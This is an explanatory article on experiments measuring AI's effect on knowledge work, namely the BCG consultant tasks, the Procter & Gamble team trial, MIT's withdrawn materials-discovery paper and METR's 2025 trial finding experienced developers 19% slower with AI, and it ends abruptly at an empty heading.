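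Each consultant got two of three tasks, with 90 minutes for each. The first was to write a Python program that cleaned and combined two datasets and found the customers with the highest average costs. The second tested statistical understanding, partly by asking consultants to find errors in the kind of analysis plan an AI might propose. The third was to build a model that predicted football matches from past results. The experiment used only tasks that ChatGPT would get wrong without human help. As a benchmark, 44 BCG data scientists did the same work without AI.

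| Task | Points below the benchmark without ChatGPT | Points below the benchmark with ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | 63 | 14 |
| Statistics | 32 | 12 |
| Prediction | 43 | 26 |

On coding, the difference between the consultants with ChatGPT and the data scientists was within the margin of error, even though more than 60% of participants had never coded or knew only the basics. But the coding score is based on how many of ten steps a person got right. Of the 167 people who submitted the coding task with ChatGPT, only five got everything right, and nobody in the control group did, so almost no one would have given a client the correct list of customers.

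After the tasks, everyone answered five technical questions without ChatGPT, on topics such as probability and selecting rows of data in Python. Those who had used ChatGPT for the tasks did no better than the control group. Wiles and colleagues compare the tool to an exoskeleton, a frame that gives its wearer strength only while it is on. BCG was more upbeat in its own account, answering "an unequivocal yes" to the question of whether AI could help workers expand their capabilities. Both descriptions fit the data, because the consultants could do new work with ChatGPT but had not learned how to do it themselves. However, five questions after a few hours of practice are a weak test of learning, and Wiles and colleagues expect that months of use might have a different effect.

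After an afternoon of using the tool, the ChatGPT users also judged its abilities less accurately than the control group did. Asked how likely GPT-4 was to solve certain problems, such as finding the best move in a game of tic-tac-toe, they gave estimates 5 to 10 percentage points higher than the control group's on the four problems it could not solve.

These data-science tasks complicate the definition of the frontier because ChatGPT failed them on its own, as GPT-4 failed the Kleding case, yet people did much better with ChatGPT's help. The most likely explanation is the difference in what people could do unaided. Consultants usually solved the Kleding case without AI, so following GPT-4 meant replacing a good answer with a bad one. Few could write the Python program, so even a partly wrong draft helped. If this explanation is right, AI helps people most outside their field, and experts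 working within their field have more to lose by trusting it.

### Individuals and pairs at Procter & Gamble

An AI tool might replace some of what a colleague contributes to a team. In the summer of 2024, four of the researchers from the first BCG experiment and their co-authors tested this at Procter & Gamble, the consumer goods company. The working paper, *The Cybernetic Teammate* (Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues, 2025), has a sample of 776 professionals, and the later version in *Organization Science* has 791.

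The participants worked on real product-development problems. They were randomly assigned to work alone or with a colleague, and with or without AI, making four groups. According to Fortune (2025), each pair had one person from the commercial side and one from research and development.

Individuals with AI did as well as pairs without it. Orrell's *The Surprising Benefits of 'Cooperative' AI* reports that AI raised the quality of an individual's solution by 0.37 standard deviations, enough to lift a typical participant above about 64% of those working alone without AI. IADS's *The Cybernetic Teammate* (2025), a summary for retailers, adds that people using AI spent 12% to 16% less time, which means they worked about 1.14 to 1.19 times as fast.

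The 0.37 figure compares individuals with and without AI, so it measures the tool's effect better than the finding that one person using AI matched two people without it. If two people working on the same problem produce a proposal only slightly better than one person's, AI has to improve one person's proposal only slightly to match theirs. The match therefore doesn't show that AI doubles output per person.

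The gain is also far smaller than in the shoe task, where GPT-4 raised grades by almost three standard deviations of the control group's scores. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because each consultant's grade was an average over 18 answers, which evens out luck and makes the same improvement look larger in standard deviations. The problems differed too. The consultants answered general questions about an imaginary shoe, which draw on the kind of business writing GPT-4 was trained on, whereas the Procter & Gamble staff worked on their own company's products.

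### Set tasks and specialist work

Because everyone did the same task, graders could compare the quality of the results, which the pull request counts in the Copilot studies mostly did not measure. A study that only counted or timed finished notes would not have shown the Kleding result, because AI helped by both measures.

These designs provide much less evidence about specialists. Like the Google engineers who worked on unfamiliar code, the BCG consultants were new to the footwear business, and all the available information about Kleding was in two files. The Procter & Gamble trial comes closer to testing specialists because people worked on their own employer's problems, but it measured the quality of proposals rather than product sales.

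The tasks were also short. In the BCG experiments each lasted 90 minutes at most, so nobody had to deal with the consequences of an early mistake, answer a client's objections or build on last month's work. On a real project, a consultant who misjudged a case like Kleding might have heard from the chief executive and learned when to distrust GPT-4, or the error might have delayed the project by months. An experiment that gives people a tool and encourages them to use it also cannot show how much they would choose to use it at work. Dell'Acqua and colleagues acknowledge that early adopters tend to be more confident with technology, which could widen the gaps between workers that AI narrowed in their experiment. Measuring these effects requires following specialists in their own jobs for months or years.

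## The materials-discovery paper that MIT disowned, 2024 to 2025

In late 2024, *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation* (Toner-Rodgers, 2024) described an experiment with more than a thousand scientists at one company and reported that AI had raised the number of new materials they discovered by 44%. Toner-Rodgers was a doctoral student in economics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). In May 2025, MIT announced that it had no confidence in his data and asked for the paper to be withdrawn.

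His figures are therefore not evidence about AI. They still matter because they reached policymakers and forecasters before MIT's announcement, and many readers probably remember the 44% without knowing that MIT disowned the paper.

### The experiment as he described it

Toner-Rodgers described the company, which he did not name, as a large American firm whose laboratory developed materials ranging from metal alloys to polymers. He said that its scientists had received a tool for inverse design. Normally a scientist thinks of a compound and then finds out what properties it has. With inverse design, she states the properties she wants, such as how strongly the material should bend light, and the software proposes structures that might have them. She then decides which proposals to make and test, because many turn out to be unstable or useless.

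The tool was a specialized neural network, not a chatbot. It represented a material as a graph of atoms and the bonds between them. Toner-Rodgers wrote that the firm trained it on known structures, then on the properties needed for particular uses, and finally on the results of its own scientists' tests.

By his account, the firm didn't know what effect the tool would have, so it rolled the tool out in random order. The 221 teams received it in three waves of 404, 419 and 195 scientists, about six months apart, starting in May 2022. This would have been a staggered difference-in-differences study.

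Toner-Rodgers said he had records from May 2020 to June 2024, including patent filings, product prototypes and 1.6 million log entries in which scientists noted their tasks and how long each took. He reported using the language model Claude 3.5 to sort the entries by whether the scientists were thinking of materials, judging which candidates to pursue, or experimenting. He also said he surveyed all 1,018 scientists and received 447 replies.

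### The claimed results

| Outcome | Claimed effect of the tool |
|---|---|
| New materials | 44% more |
| Patent filings | 39% more |
| Prototypes using the new materials | 17% more |
| Prototypes per dollar of research spending | 13% to 15% more |
| New materials from the top tenth of scientists | 81% more |
| New materials from the bottom third | Little change |
| Share of research time spent on ideas | Fell from 39% to under 16% |
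| Share of research time spent judging candidates | Rose from 23% to 40% |
| Satisfaction with the work | Fell for 82% of scientists surveyed |

Toner-Rodgers reported that materials and patents increased after five or six months and prototypes after more than a year. He suggested that prototypes increased less because some materials had not yet reached that stage, because prototyping was a bottleneck, or because the firm was now attempting more ambitious products.

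He used records from before the rollout to estimate how good each scientist was at having ideas and at judging candidate materials, and he concluded that judgment explained more than 80% of the difference in gains between the best and worst scientists. In his telling, the best judges learned over several months which of the tool's suggestions to ignore, while the worst did no better than choosing at random and spent their time testing materials that failed. Scientists disliked the change because the tool had taken over the part of the job they enjoyed most. Of those surveyed, 73% said their skills were going to waste.

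### Why economists believed it

Economists had good reasons to want a paper like this. The existing trials mostly used short exercises or counted pull requests, and none followed scientists through a whole research process. This paper reported random assignment at a real company, with results for discoveries, patents and products. It also offered an explanation that fits comparative advantage, the standard economic idea that people should specialize in what they do relatively best. Toner-Rodgers reported that scientists who were especially good at judging shifted 46% more of their time from ideas to judgment than those who were not.

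The findings did not look designed to please his mentors. David Autor, a labor economist at MIT, had hoped that AI would narrow gaps between workers, but in the paper the tool widened them. Daron Acemoglu, who won a Nobel prize in economics in 2024, doubted that AI would raise productivity much, but the reported gains were large. Both still praised the work in the Wall Street Journal in December 2024. Acemoglu called it "fantastic" and Autor said he was "floored".

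The paper spread quickly. Marginal Revolution (2024), a widely read economics blog, posted the abstract in November. The same month, Toner-Rodgers presented the work at the National Bureau of Economic Research, the main American network of research economists, and a witness cited it in testimony to Congress. *Nature* covered it in its news pages a few weeks later.

### From the first email to MIT's statement

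*An MIT Student Awed Top Economists With His AI Study*, a November 2025 Wall Street Journal investigation by Dugan and Lahart, gives the fullest chronology. Around the end of 2024, the paper reached Charles Elkan, a computer scientist at the University of California, San Diego, who had led machine-learning teams at Amazon. He thought the technology sounded too good for a tool deployed in 2022. He knew of only two American materials companies that employed as many scientists as the paper described, 3M and Corning, and he wondered why either would keep such a success secret. On January 5, 2025, he emailed Autor and Acemoglu to question the paper's academic integrity, and they began to investigate.

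On January 31, Corning complained to the World Intellectual Property Organization, the United Nations agency that handles disputes over web domains, about a domain that combined its name with the word "research". The agency found that Toner-Rodgers had apparently registered it. He did not respond, and Corning won control of the domain. The holder of such a domain can send emails that appear to come from the company. Some commentators suspect that he used it to make his data look genuine, but this is a guess.

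Autor and Acemoglu took their concerns to MIT's Committee on Discipline in February. Toner-Rodgers continued to promote the paper and presented it at an online Materials Research Society workshop on March 5.

On May 16, MIT stated in *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025) that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data" and none in the truth of the research. Acemoglu and Autor said in a joint statement that people should not rely on the findings in academic or public discussion. They said they spoke out because the paper was influencing projections about AI and science even though no journal had published it.

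MIT had told Toner-Rodgers to ask arXiv, the public archive where he had posted the paper, to withdraw it, because the university understood that only an author could make this request. He had not done so by May 16, so the committee asked arXiv to mark the paper as withdrawn. arXiv then removed it. According to an editor's note that The Atlantic attached to a podcast about the paper, arXiv's reasons were doubts about the data and incomplete requirements from an institutional review board, which checks the ethics of research on people.

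MIT also contacted *The Quarterly Journal of Economics*, a leading journal to which Toner-Rodgers had submitted the paper, but MIT published only its letter to arXiv. His website had listed the paper as "revise and resubmit" at the journal, which means that the editors had asked for changes without accepting or rejecting it. The journal had not published the paper, so it had nothing to retract. MIT did not report what the editors did next.

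### What MIT has not disclosed

MIT has not said whether the experiment described in the paper took place. It has also not revealed the outcome of its disciplinary review, citing student privacy law and its own policy. It said its statement was meant to limit "the effects of misconduct" but did not specify the misconduct. It said the author was no longer at MIT, but not whether he left or was expelled.

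Dugan and Lahart describe a WhatsApp message that Toner-Rodgers sent to other students in May 2025. He wrote that he really had obtained data from a large materials company, but had faked an agreement to use them after the company wanted to pull out. He called this "a huge and embarrassing act of dishonesty". He did not respond to the reporters' calls and messages.

Corning and 3M told the Journal that they had neither run the experiment nor shared data with him. Their denials are strong evidence against the most obvious candidates, though they don't rule out every company. Dugan and Lahart write that he appears to have invented the entire study, and that nobody has challenged his earlier research at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York.

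### Warning signs about the company and its tool

On the day of MIT's statement, a materials scientist published *AI, Materials, and Fraud, Oh My!* on the blog The BS Detector, listing what should have raised suspicion about the paper. A physicist who works on computational materials science made a similar list in *A widely shared AI productivity paper was retracted, is possibly fraudulent*. Both posts were written in hindsight, but most of what they list was in the paper from the start.

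Very few companies could have been the one Toner-Rodgers described. His sample of 1,018 scientists excluded managers and technicians, and all of them worked mainly on discovering materials: metals (32%), biomaterials (25%), polymers (24%), and ceramics and glasses (19%). The BS Detector names 3M, DuPont, Dow and Corning as the nearest matches and finds none of them a good fit, particularly given the share working on metals. A real laboratory is also unlikely to have hundreds of teams of similar size that do similar work and track the same measures, which someone in the industry would have known but an economist might not.

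Both posts ask why a company would run a large experiment and then hand the results to one student. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the three companies that tested Copilot also shared their data with academics. But that study had six authors, whereas Toner-Rodgers was the only author of a paper that drew on patent texts, crystal structures, accounts, work logs and a survey. He had also started at MIT only in 2023, after the supposed rollout was under way.

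The technology described in the paper also raised doubts. According to the physicist, nobody would use a single tool to design both ceramics and polymers, and computer modeling of glasses is especially hard. Toner-Rodgers himself cited a 2024 analysis of 2.2 million crystal structures from Google DeepMind's materials tool. The analysis found little evidence of compounds that were at once new, credible and useful, which gave readers reason to question how an unknown firm had done so much better two years earlier.

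### Measurements that materials scientists doubted

Toner-Rodgers claimed to have compared each new crystal's atomic structure with more than 150,000 known ones to show that the new materials were original. The BS Detector's author points out that this is difficult even for specialists, and that a single similarity scale makes little sense across different classes of material. A new alloy may differ from older alloys far less than a new polymer differs from older polymers, so the scores would need careful adjustment, which the paper never mentions. The critic also noticed that the published distribution of scores closely resembled a chart from a study of drugs that Toner-Rodgers had cited.

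The share of crystals he reported, 64% of all the materials, is also oddly high. Only 51% of his scientists worked on metals, ceramics and glasses, and glasses are not crystals. The figure isn't impossible, because some polymers and biomaterials are crystalline.

He measured quality as the average distance between the properties scientists aimed for and those they got. Some properties vary over many powers of ten, so they could dominate the average. Laboratories also often want a material that is cheaper, more durable or easier to manufacture, and such aims are hard for scientists to reduce to one target number or record consistently.

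The results were also unusually consistent. Nearly every measure improved, and the survey results matched the work logs. The firm even dismissed or reassigned almost 10% of the scientists with the weakest judgment, against fewer than 2% of the others, in a final month that the paper left out of its main analysis. Trials of complicated work rarely produce such consistent results. In the Copilot trials, for example, the confidence intervals at two of three companies included zero effect. But consistency alone is a poor test of whether results are real, because some real effects are large and consistent, such as GPT-4's effect on the consultants' shoe proposals.

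### Arithmetic that any reader could have checked

Readers could spot some of the paper's problems without knowing anything about materials. Economists put stars next to an estimate to show how unlikely it would be if there were no effect. An estimate must be about twice its standard error to pass the 5% level and about 2.6 times to pass the 1% level. Several of Toner-Rodgers's stars did not match the estimates and standard errors he reported.

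| Claimed effect of the tool on | Estimate | Standard error | Estimate divided by error | Level he marked | Level the numbers support |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New materials, without adjustments | 0.195 | 0.105 | 1.9 | 1% | 10% |
| Prototypes, without adjustments | 0.024 | 0.015 | 1.6 | 5% | Not even 10% |
| Share of materials in the top tenth for large-scale properties | 0.0014 | 0.008 | 0.2 | 5% | None |
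| New materials, by negative binomial regression | 0.098 | 0.009 | 10.9 | 5% | Far beyond 1% |

Toner-Rodgers wrote that Poisson and negative binomial regressions, two methods for analyzing counts, gave nearly the same results as his main method, but his Poisson estimate implies about 40% more materials and his negative binomial estimate about 10% more. The three standard errors in his Poisson table are also identical, to three decimal places, to those in another table that used a different method and scale. Two separate calculations would almost never match that closely.

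The survey figures are also inconsistent. Toner-Rodgers gave the scientists' average time at the firm as 7.1 years, but survey respondents averaged 8.3 years and non-respondents 10.6. The overall average has to lie between those two. The survey came at the end of the period, which could explain part of the difference. But then the scientists should also have been older, and the survey table lists them as about a year younger.

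The paper had enough errors to justify asking for the raw data and the code, which would have been a quicker test than any argument about crystals. The errors don't prove that he invented the data, because honest drafts also contain misplaced significance stars and numbers copied into the wrong cell, and referees often catch them.

Dugan and Lahart found other evidence, not available to ordinary readers, by comparing a draft from April 2024 with one from September. The number of teams had fallen from 421 to 221, and the share of idea generation that AI handled had fallen from more than three-quarters to 57%. Researchers sometimes change which teams they include or how they classify tasks, so a mentor who saw both drafts might have accepted an explanation, but the changes were worth asking about. Economists at MIT have since discussed checking the raw data behind graduate students' papers.

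### Who relied on the paper

Stanford's list *Instances of Scientific Misconduct* names two public bodies that referred to the study: the Congressional Research Service, which briefs members of Congress, in a report on generative AI at work dated March 27, 2025, and the European Central Bank, in *The transformative power of AI*, dated April 1. Both publications appeared after MIT's committee had received the case in February and before the university said anything in public. Confidentiality protected a student who might have been innocent, but it also meant that these writers had no warning.

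80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice and writes about AI risks, also cited the paper in arguing that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at most kinds of work, could arrive by 2030. The physicist who criticized the study in *A widely shared AI productivity paper was retracted, is possibly fraudulent* had accepted its findings at first, and counted dozens of academic citations to it by May 2025.

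Some of those who spread the claims have corrected them. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) discussed the study on his blog in February and later added a postscript about MIT's statement. The host of a recorded seminar by Toner-Rodgers, *(WITHDRAWN) Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*, now links to the same statement. These corrections help only people who return to the page. An academic paper that cites the 44% figure will keep doing so unless it is corrected, and a later writer may take the number from it without seeing the original.

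### What the withdrawal does to the evidence

Withdrawing a study removes evidence for an effect but doesn't provide evidence against it. Suppose that in 2024 an investor thought there was a 50% chance that tools like this one greatly speed up materials discovery, and that reading the paper raised her estimate to 80%. Her odds went from 1:1 to 4:1, which means she considered the results four times as likely if the tools had this effect as if they didn't. But if the data are unreliable, she could have seen the same results either way, so she should go back to 50%, not down to 20%.

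She should also discard any other conclusions she drew from the paper, such as that AI helps the best scientists most or makes research less enjoyable. If she read about it in a newspaper, a central bank's publication and a forecast, she may have counted one study three times. The case that AI speeds up science now has to rest on the other studies of scientists.

One reader who commented on the physicist's post agreed that the paper now provides essentially no information but found the size of the claimed gain plausible. He wrote that for about a decade, companies selling machine-learning software for materials research have reported that it cuts the number of experiments needed to reach a target by 50% to 70%. Those figures come from the companies' own case studies and marketing, and they measure a reduction in experiments rather than an increase in discoveries.

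## The trial that found experienced developers slower with AI, 2025

By the start of 2025, researchers had timed programmers on unfamiliar exercises and counted the output of programmers in their ordinary jobs. But none of the six earlier studies that Becker and colleagues compared with theirs had timed experts on their own projects, using tasks fixed in advance. METR wanted to fill this gap because it was looking for early signs that AI could greatly speed up AI research. It told the developers it recruited that standard coding tests were a poor guide to this because they are artificial and lack the detail of real software work.

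Joel Becker, Nate Rush, Beth Barnes and David Rein, all of METR, published the trial in July 2025. It found that developers took 19% longer when they could use AI, which surprised almost everyone involved, including the developers.

### Sixteen developers and their projects

METR found its participants through its own contacts, online forums, and the contributor lists of popular projects on GitHub. Of the 51 people who filled in a survey, about 20 had enough time and enough experience with their project to take part. Some dropped out early, and METR excluded one developer for widely using AI on tasks where it was forbidden, which left 16.

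The developers in the trial typically had more than ten years of programming experience. On average, they had worked on their project for five years and made 1,500 commits to it. The projects included scikit-learn, a widely used machine-learning library, and GHC, the main compiler for the programming language Haskell. The average project was about ten years old and had 1.1 million lines of code and more than 700 contributors.

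METR paid developers $150 an hour for work they already wanted to do. The researchers considered paying a bonus for each finished task, which would have encouraged speed but could also have led developers to lower their standards or split their work into smaller pieces.

### From a to-do list to a timed task

Each developer listed real work on the project, such as bugs to fix and features to add, and split anything longer than about two hours into smaller tasks where possible. The developer then forecast how long each task would take with and without AI. After the forecasts, METR randomly assigned each task to either allow or forbid AI. Developers could use AI on 136 of the completed tasks and could not use it on 110.

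On the tasks without AI, developers couldn't use chatbots or any autocomplete that relied on a language model. They could still search the web, even though some search engines use AI. On the other tasks, they could use any AI tool or none, so METR measured the effect of having access to AI.

METR gave the developers Cursor Pro subscriptions and a 30-minute introductory call. It checked that each could ask Cursor's agent to edit a file in their own project, accept the edit and undo it. Most used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet or Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then among the strongest models available. In 16% of the recorded sessions where AI was allowed, the developer never prompted a model, though most still had AI autocomplete.

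The developers recorded their own working time in two parts, the time before they submitted a pull request for review and the time spent on changes after the first review. They didn't count waiting, so if a reviewer took three days to reply and the changes took 20 minutes, the developer recorded 20 minutes. This was a much stricter standard for finishing a task than in the freelancers' toy server task, because a reviewer could still ask for more work on a hasty change that passed the tests. About a tenth of the tasks had not been through review when the trial ended, and for those the researchers filled in the average time after review for tasks in the same condition.

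### How the times became a 19% effect

Because chance gave the AI group slightly longer tasks, judging by the forecasts, Becker and colleagues adjusted for those forecasts by fitting the following equation to all the tasks:

$$\log T_i = \alpha + \beta\,\mathrm{AI}_i + \delta \log \hat{T}_i + \varepsilon_i$$

Here $T_i$ is the time that task $i$ took, and $\hat{T}_i$ is the developer's forecast of its time without AI. $\mathrm{AI}_i$ is 1 if AI was allowed and 0 if it wasn't, and $\varepsilon_i$ is whatever the rest of the equation leaves unexplained. The number of interest is $\beta$, the average difference in log time between AI and non-AI tasks that had the same forecast. Because a difference in logs corresponds to a ratio of times, the percentage change is

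$$S = e^{\beta} - 1$$

The published 19% slowdown corresponds to a $\beta$ of about 0.17. The 95% interval for $\beta$ runs from about 0.02 to 0.33, or a slowdown of 2% to 39%.

The forecast works as a control because developers made it before they knew whether they could use AI, so the assignment couldn't influence it. It only needs to help distinguish long tasks from short ones, and it did. The correlation between forecast and actual time was 0.59 for tasks without AI and 0.64 for tasks with it. The forecast doesn't need to be accurate. If every developer forecast half the true time, $\alpha$ would absorb the error and $\beta$ would stay the same.

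Converting $\beta$ to a change in average time also requires assuming that the unexplained variation is about the same with and without AI. If AI made a few tasks take far longer than expected, the average time would rise by more than $\beta$ implies. The researchers checked the residuals and saw no sign that the assumption failed.

### What everyone expected

METR also asked 34 economists and 54 machine-learning experts to predict the result. Both groups read a description of the trial and its projects, and METR paid them more for accurate predictions, up to $50 or $100. The last column of the table below applies each percentage to a task that would take two hours without AI.

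| | Change in completion time with AI | A two-hour task would take |
|---|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | 39% shorter | 73 minutes |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | 38% shorter | 74 minutes |
| Developers' forecast before the tasks | 24% shorter | 91 minutes |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | 20% shorter | 96 minutes |
| Measured result | 19% longer | 143 minutes |

The developers had recorded their own times, so they knew how long their AI tasks had taken. They misjudged how long the same work would have taken without AI. On average, a task that needed 100 minutes without AI took 119 with it. A developer who believed AI had saved 20% on that task must have thought it would have taken about 149 minutes without AI.

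The estimate made after the trial is less reliable than the others because each of the sixteen developers gave only one number for the whole trial, in an exit survey. METR averaged the answers, giving more weight to developers who had completed more tasks. The answers were close to the forecasts the same developers had made for each task.

The developers had some sense of where AI would help. On tasks where they expected it to save at least a third of the time, they were no slower with it. The less help they expected, the larger the slowdown. A developer who used AI only when she expected it to save a lot of time might have avoided most of the slowdown.

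METR (2025), in a post about how it communicates research, explained that it considered leading with the gap between belief and measurement, which has stronger evidence than the slowdown. The top of the interval for the developers' speed is close to no effect, which is still far from a 20% saving. METR also expected the gap to hold in more settings than the 19% figure. It nevertheless put the slowdown in the title of its main chart, because it trusted the measurement and thought that "developers overestimate speedup" would understate the result. It also worried that its own views might shape the message. Many of its researchers believe that AI is advancing quickly, so if they were overestimating AI, playing down the slowdown would mislead readers.

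That was probably the right decision, although the headline was easier to misread. Readers who remember only that AI slowed developers down will apply the result too widely, and those who remember only that developers overestimated the benefit might assume there was still some benefit.

### Where the time went

The developers recorded their screens while they worked. METR had people label 128 of the recordings in steps of roughly ten seconds. These recordings covered about 143 hours, or 29% of the total working time. The labels distinguished activities such as writing code, reading it, testing, writing a prompt, waiting for the AI and checking what it produced. After removing recordings with technical faults, forbidden AI use or a large mismatch with the reported time, the researchers analyzed 74.

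With AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information, but they had to write prompts, wait for replies and check the results. Reviewing and cleaning up AI output took about 9% of their time, and waiting took about 4%. For a 119-minute task, that is almost 16 minutes, not counting time spent on prompts. They were also idle for longer. One developer said he passed the time on Twitter while the AI generated code.

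In *Not So Fast*, Newman (2025) took into account that tasks took longer overall with AI, so an equal share of time meant more minutes. He found that testing and debugging took about as long in both conditions. AI saved a modest amount of time on research and writing, but the extra work of dealing with it took more time than it saved. Newman, a co-founder of Google Docs, discussed the study with the researchers before it was published.

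The recordings can't explain the whole 19% slowdown. Labelers started with the shorter ones, partly to save money, and Newman reports that many of the tasks with the largest slowdowns are missing. The recordings show how a typical short task went, but they may leave out sessions in which using AI delayed a developer by hours.

### Twenty-one possible causes

Becker and colleagues listed 21 features of the trial that might have caused the slowdown, then used the recordings, surveys, interviews and comparisons between groups of tasks to look for evidence for and against each.

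| Verdict | Possible causes |
|---|---|
| Probably contributed (5) | Overoptimism about AI; developers' familiarity with their projects; large and complex projects; unreliable AI output; undocumented knowledge that the AI lacked |
| Unclear (10) | Overuse of AI because of the trial; unusual tasks; AI widening the scope of tasks; the order in which developers did tasks; who agreed to take part; trading speed for ease; poorer first drafts; weak skills with the tools; waiting for AI; better ways of using the models that nobody tried |
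| Probably did not contribute (6) | An unfamiliar code editor; cheating or too little use of AI; unfinished tasks; the way of measuring time; the statistical method; outdated models |

The trial was too small to test so many explanations separately, and the researchers call this part of their work speculative. The five likely causes also overlap, so nobody can say how much of the 19% slowdown each one accounts for.

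Overoptimism explains why access to an optional tool might slow developers down. Someone who accurately judged AI's usefulness on each task would do at least as well with access as without it. The developers in the trial expected AI to help even where it didn't, so they kept using it.

Developers' familiarity with the project made it harder for AI to speed them up. In the second half of the trial, developers rated their experience with each type of task and how much they would need to look up. The slowdown was larger on tasks they knew well and on those they could do from memory. One developer who had never worked with Git hooks, scripts that run automatically when someone saves changes to a project, estimated that a task involving them would have taken three more hours without AI. Another said of the part of the code he maintained that "there is no way agent mode can do better than me."

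Project size plausibly contributed to the slowdown, though the evidence comes mostly from what developers said. One asked AI for a large reorganization of the code and got as many new errors as fixes. Another found that Cursor's agent began editing unrelated parts of a very large file. Earlier research has also found that AI does worse in complex environments.

The trial has better data on the reliability of AI suggestions. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the suggestions Cursor generated. Three quarters of them said they read every line of AI code, and 56% said they often had to make major changes to it. Even a rejected suggestion takes time to request, read and test. One developer spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI before deleting everything and writing the code himself.

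Some of those rejections involved knowledge that the developers had never written down. A developer might know, for example, that a strange-looking line has to stay because old data depends on it. A model given only the code might remove it. Developers compared the AI to a new contributor who puts changes in the wrong place. Explaining this knowledge in a prompt is slow, and an expert may not realize that she needs to.

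METR later tested an AI agent working alone on a small set of tasks from the trial, and the results fit these explanations. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), the agent's code often passed all the tests but very rarely passed a manual review. In the trial paper, Becker and colleagues mention that agents using Claude 3.7 Sonnet often got the core of a change right but left out documentation, tests or the required formatting. These findings help reconcile the trial with METR's other research, in which AI systems completed software tasks that take people an hour or two, because a computer could score those tasks automatically.

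### A participant's month with jsdom

Domenic Denicola, one of the 16 developers, has run jsdom since 2012 and is now its only active maintainer. The program imitates much of a web browser and is mainly useful for automated testing. He worked on 19 tasks for METR over five weeks in March and April 2025, mostly on weekends, and was allowed to use AI on about half of the tasks.

Two of his tasks with AI took much longer than he forecast. He expected to spend half an hour finding out why some tests ran slowly, and it took him more than four hours. Writing a large batch of tests, which he had estimated at one hour, also took more than four. His forecasts for tasks without AI were sometimes wrong too, in both directions. One bug fix took six minutes instead of 20. He cautions that no single task can show whether AI slowed him down, because nobody knows how long it would have taken without it.

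His description of the work shows how the delays built up. Cursor's agent had plenty of existing tests to imitate but did not follow their conventions, so he kept correcting it and improving his instructions. After a while it could write three or four good tests in a row, but then it would go wrong in some odd way and he had to start a new session. When he asked for code that followed a published web standard, the models often used outdated knowledge of the standard instead of reading it. Google's Gemini kept adding a constant that was not in the standard and gave reasons for including it when he objected.

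Denicola found some repetitive tasks more fun with AI because getting the agent to do everything became a kind of game, though he didn't think it was faster. He had used little agent software before the trial, partly because his job at Google ruled out most outside tools, but he doubts that inexperience was a major cause of the slowdown. He thinks developers would gain more from running several agents at once and reviewing their work in turn, so that one stuck agent wouldn't hold them up. The trial did not test this.

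### Too little practice with Cursor

Many programmers who read the study suspected that the developers hadn't learned to use the tools. While 93% of the developers had used language models before, only 44% had used Cursor. Someone good at asking a chatbot questions may still have a lot to learn about directing an agent that edits files.

Becker and colleagues looked for signs of learning and found few. Developers who had used Cursor before the trial slowed down about as much as those who hadn't. Leaving out up to the first eight AI tasks each developer did made little difference. The slowdown stayed roughly constant over the first 50 hours of use.

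In the original data, only one developer had more than 50 hours of experience with Cursor, and he was faster with AI. Critics cited him as evidence that practice helps. After the paper appeared online, a second developer, who had been slower with AI, told METR that he had misreported his experience and had used Cursor for more than 100 hours before the trial. Moving his tasks into the most experienced group changes that group's estimated time saving from about 25% to roughly zero.

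This makes it unlikely that a few more days of practice would have reversed the result. It provides very little evidence about people with hundreds of hours of experience, because the trial had hardly any. The expert forecasters can't have assumed that the developers were experienced with Cursor. They expected a large speedup even though METR had told them that only 25% of the developers had used it, a preliminary figure that was too low.

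Some developers may instead have overused AI because they were in a study about it. Newman reports that developers who said they used AI as normal accounted for 70 tasks, those who were experimenting for 119, and those who used it as much as possible for 57. The normal users had a smaller slowdown but weren't faster with AI. Overuse may therefore explain part of the 19% slowdown, though the groups are small and the developers were describing their own habits.

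### Whether the slowdown could be an artifact

The small sample weakens conclusions about other people more than conclusions about these 16 developers. Three quarters of them had an estimated slowdown, but each completed only about 15 tasks, so the individual estimates are very noisy. The researchers also repeated the analysis with different choices.

| Version of the analysis | Extra time with AI |
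|---|---|
| Main estimate | 19% |
| Leaving out 25 early tasks that METR randomized by another method | 20% |
| Only developers who finished every task they had committed to | 21% |
| Only developers who used similar editors with and without AI | 24% |
| Length of screen recordings instead of reported time, where available | 25% |
| Two extreme assumptions about tasks that nobody had reviewed | 14% and 23% |

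These checks make it unlikely that the finding depends on a questionable choice by the researchers. They protect less against bad luck, because every row uses mostly the same tasks and random assignments. If chance put harder tasks in the AI group and the forecasts missed the difference, all the estimates would be too high. The interval allows for this possibility, and it comes within two points of zero.

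#### Dropped and divided tasks

Developers didn't finish 13 of the tasks they had committed to, seven without AI and six with it. If they had skipped the hardest tasks when they couldn't use AI, working without AI would have looked faster than it was. This seems to have been rare. Excluding every developer who left a non-AI task unfinished raised the estimated slowdown to 42%, although that subset is too small for the estimate to mean much.

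The developers deliberately gave up another 24 tasks, most often because the work turned out to be too hard (11 tasks) or no longer mattered (five). They said these decisions had nothing to do with AI, and the researchers reviewed the tasks and agreed.

Splitting work into pieces of two hours or less could not by itself favor either condition, because it happened before random assignment. But it did change the work METR measured. Developers said the tasks were normal but smaller than usual, and small, well-defined tasks are easier for both AI and experts. The trial also left out design discussions and reviews of other people's code, which take up some of a maintainer's time.

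#### Spillover between tasks

Recht (2025), a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, argued in *Are developers finally out of a job* that work on one task can affect another, which breaks an assumption of the trial's analysis. Under this assumption, called the stable unit treatment value assumption, the time a task takes depends on whether AI was allowed for that task and not on what happened with the other tasks.

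The trial left plenty of room for spillover between tasks. Developers chose the order of their tasks and sometimes worked on several at once. Denicola split one unfinished feature into two parts, with AI available for only one, so what he learned from the first part could save time on the second. These effects could bias the result in either direction. Messy code from an AI task could slow a later task without AI, which would hide some of the slowdown from AI. A developer who saved her non-AI tasks for her most alert hours would make AI look worse than it is.

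Becker and colleagues heard from no developer who had ordered tasks in a way that would cause spillover, but they say they can't rule it out. Spillover would have to be very large to turn a true 20% saving into a 19% loss, so it's a poor explanation for the gap between what developers believed and what the trial measured. A small bias could still remove the slowdown, since its confidence interval begins at 2%.

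#### Quality and effort

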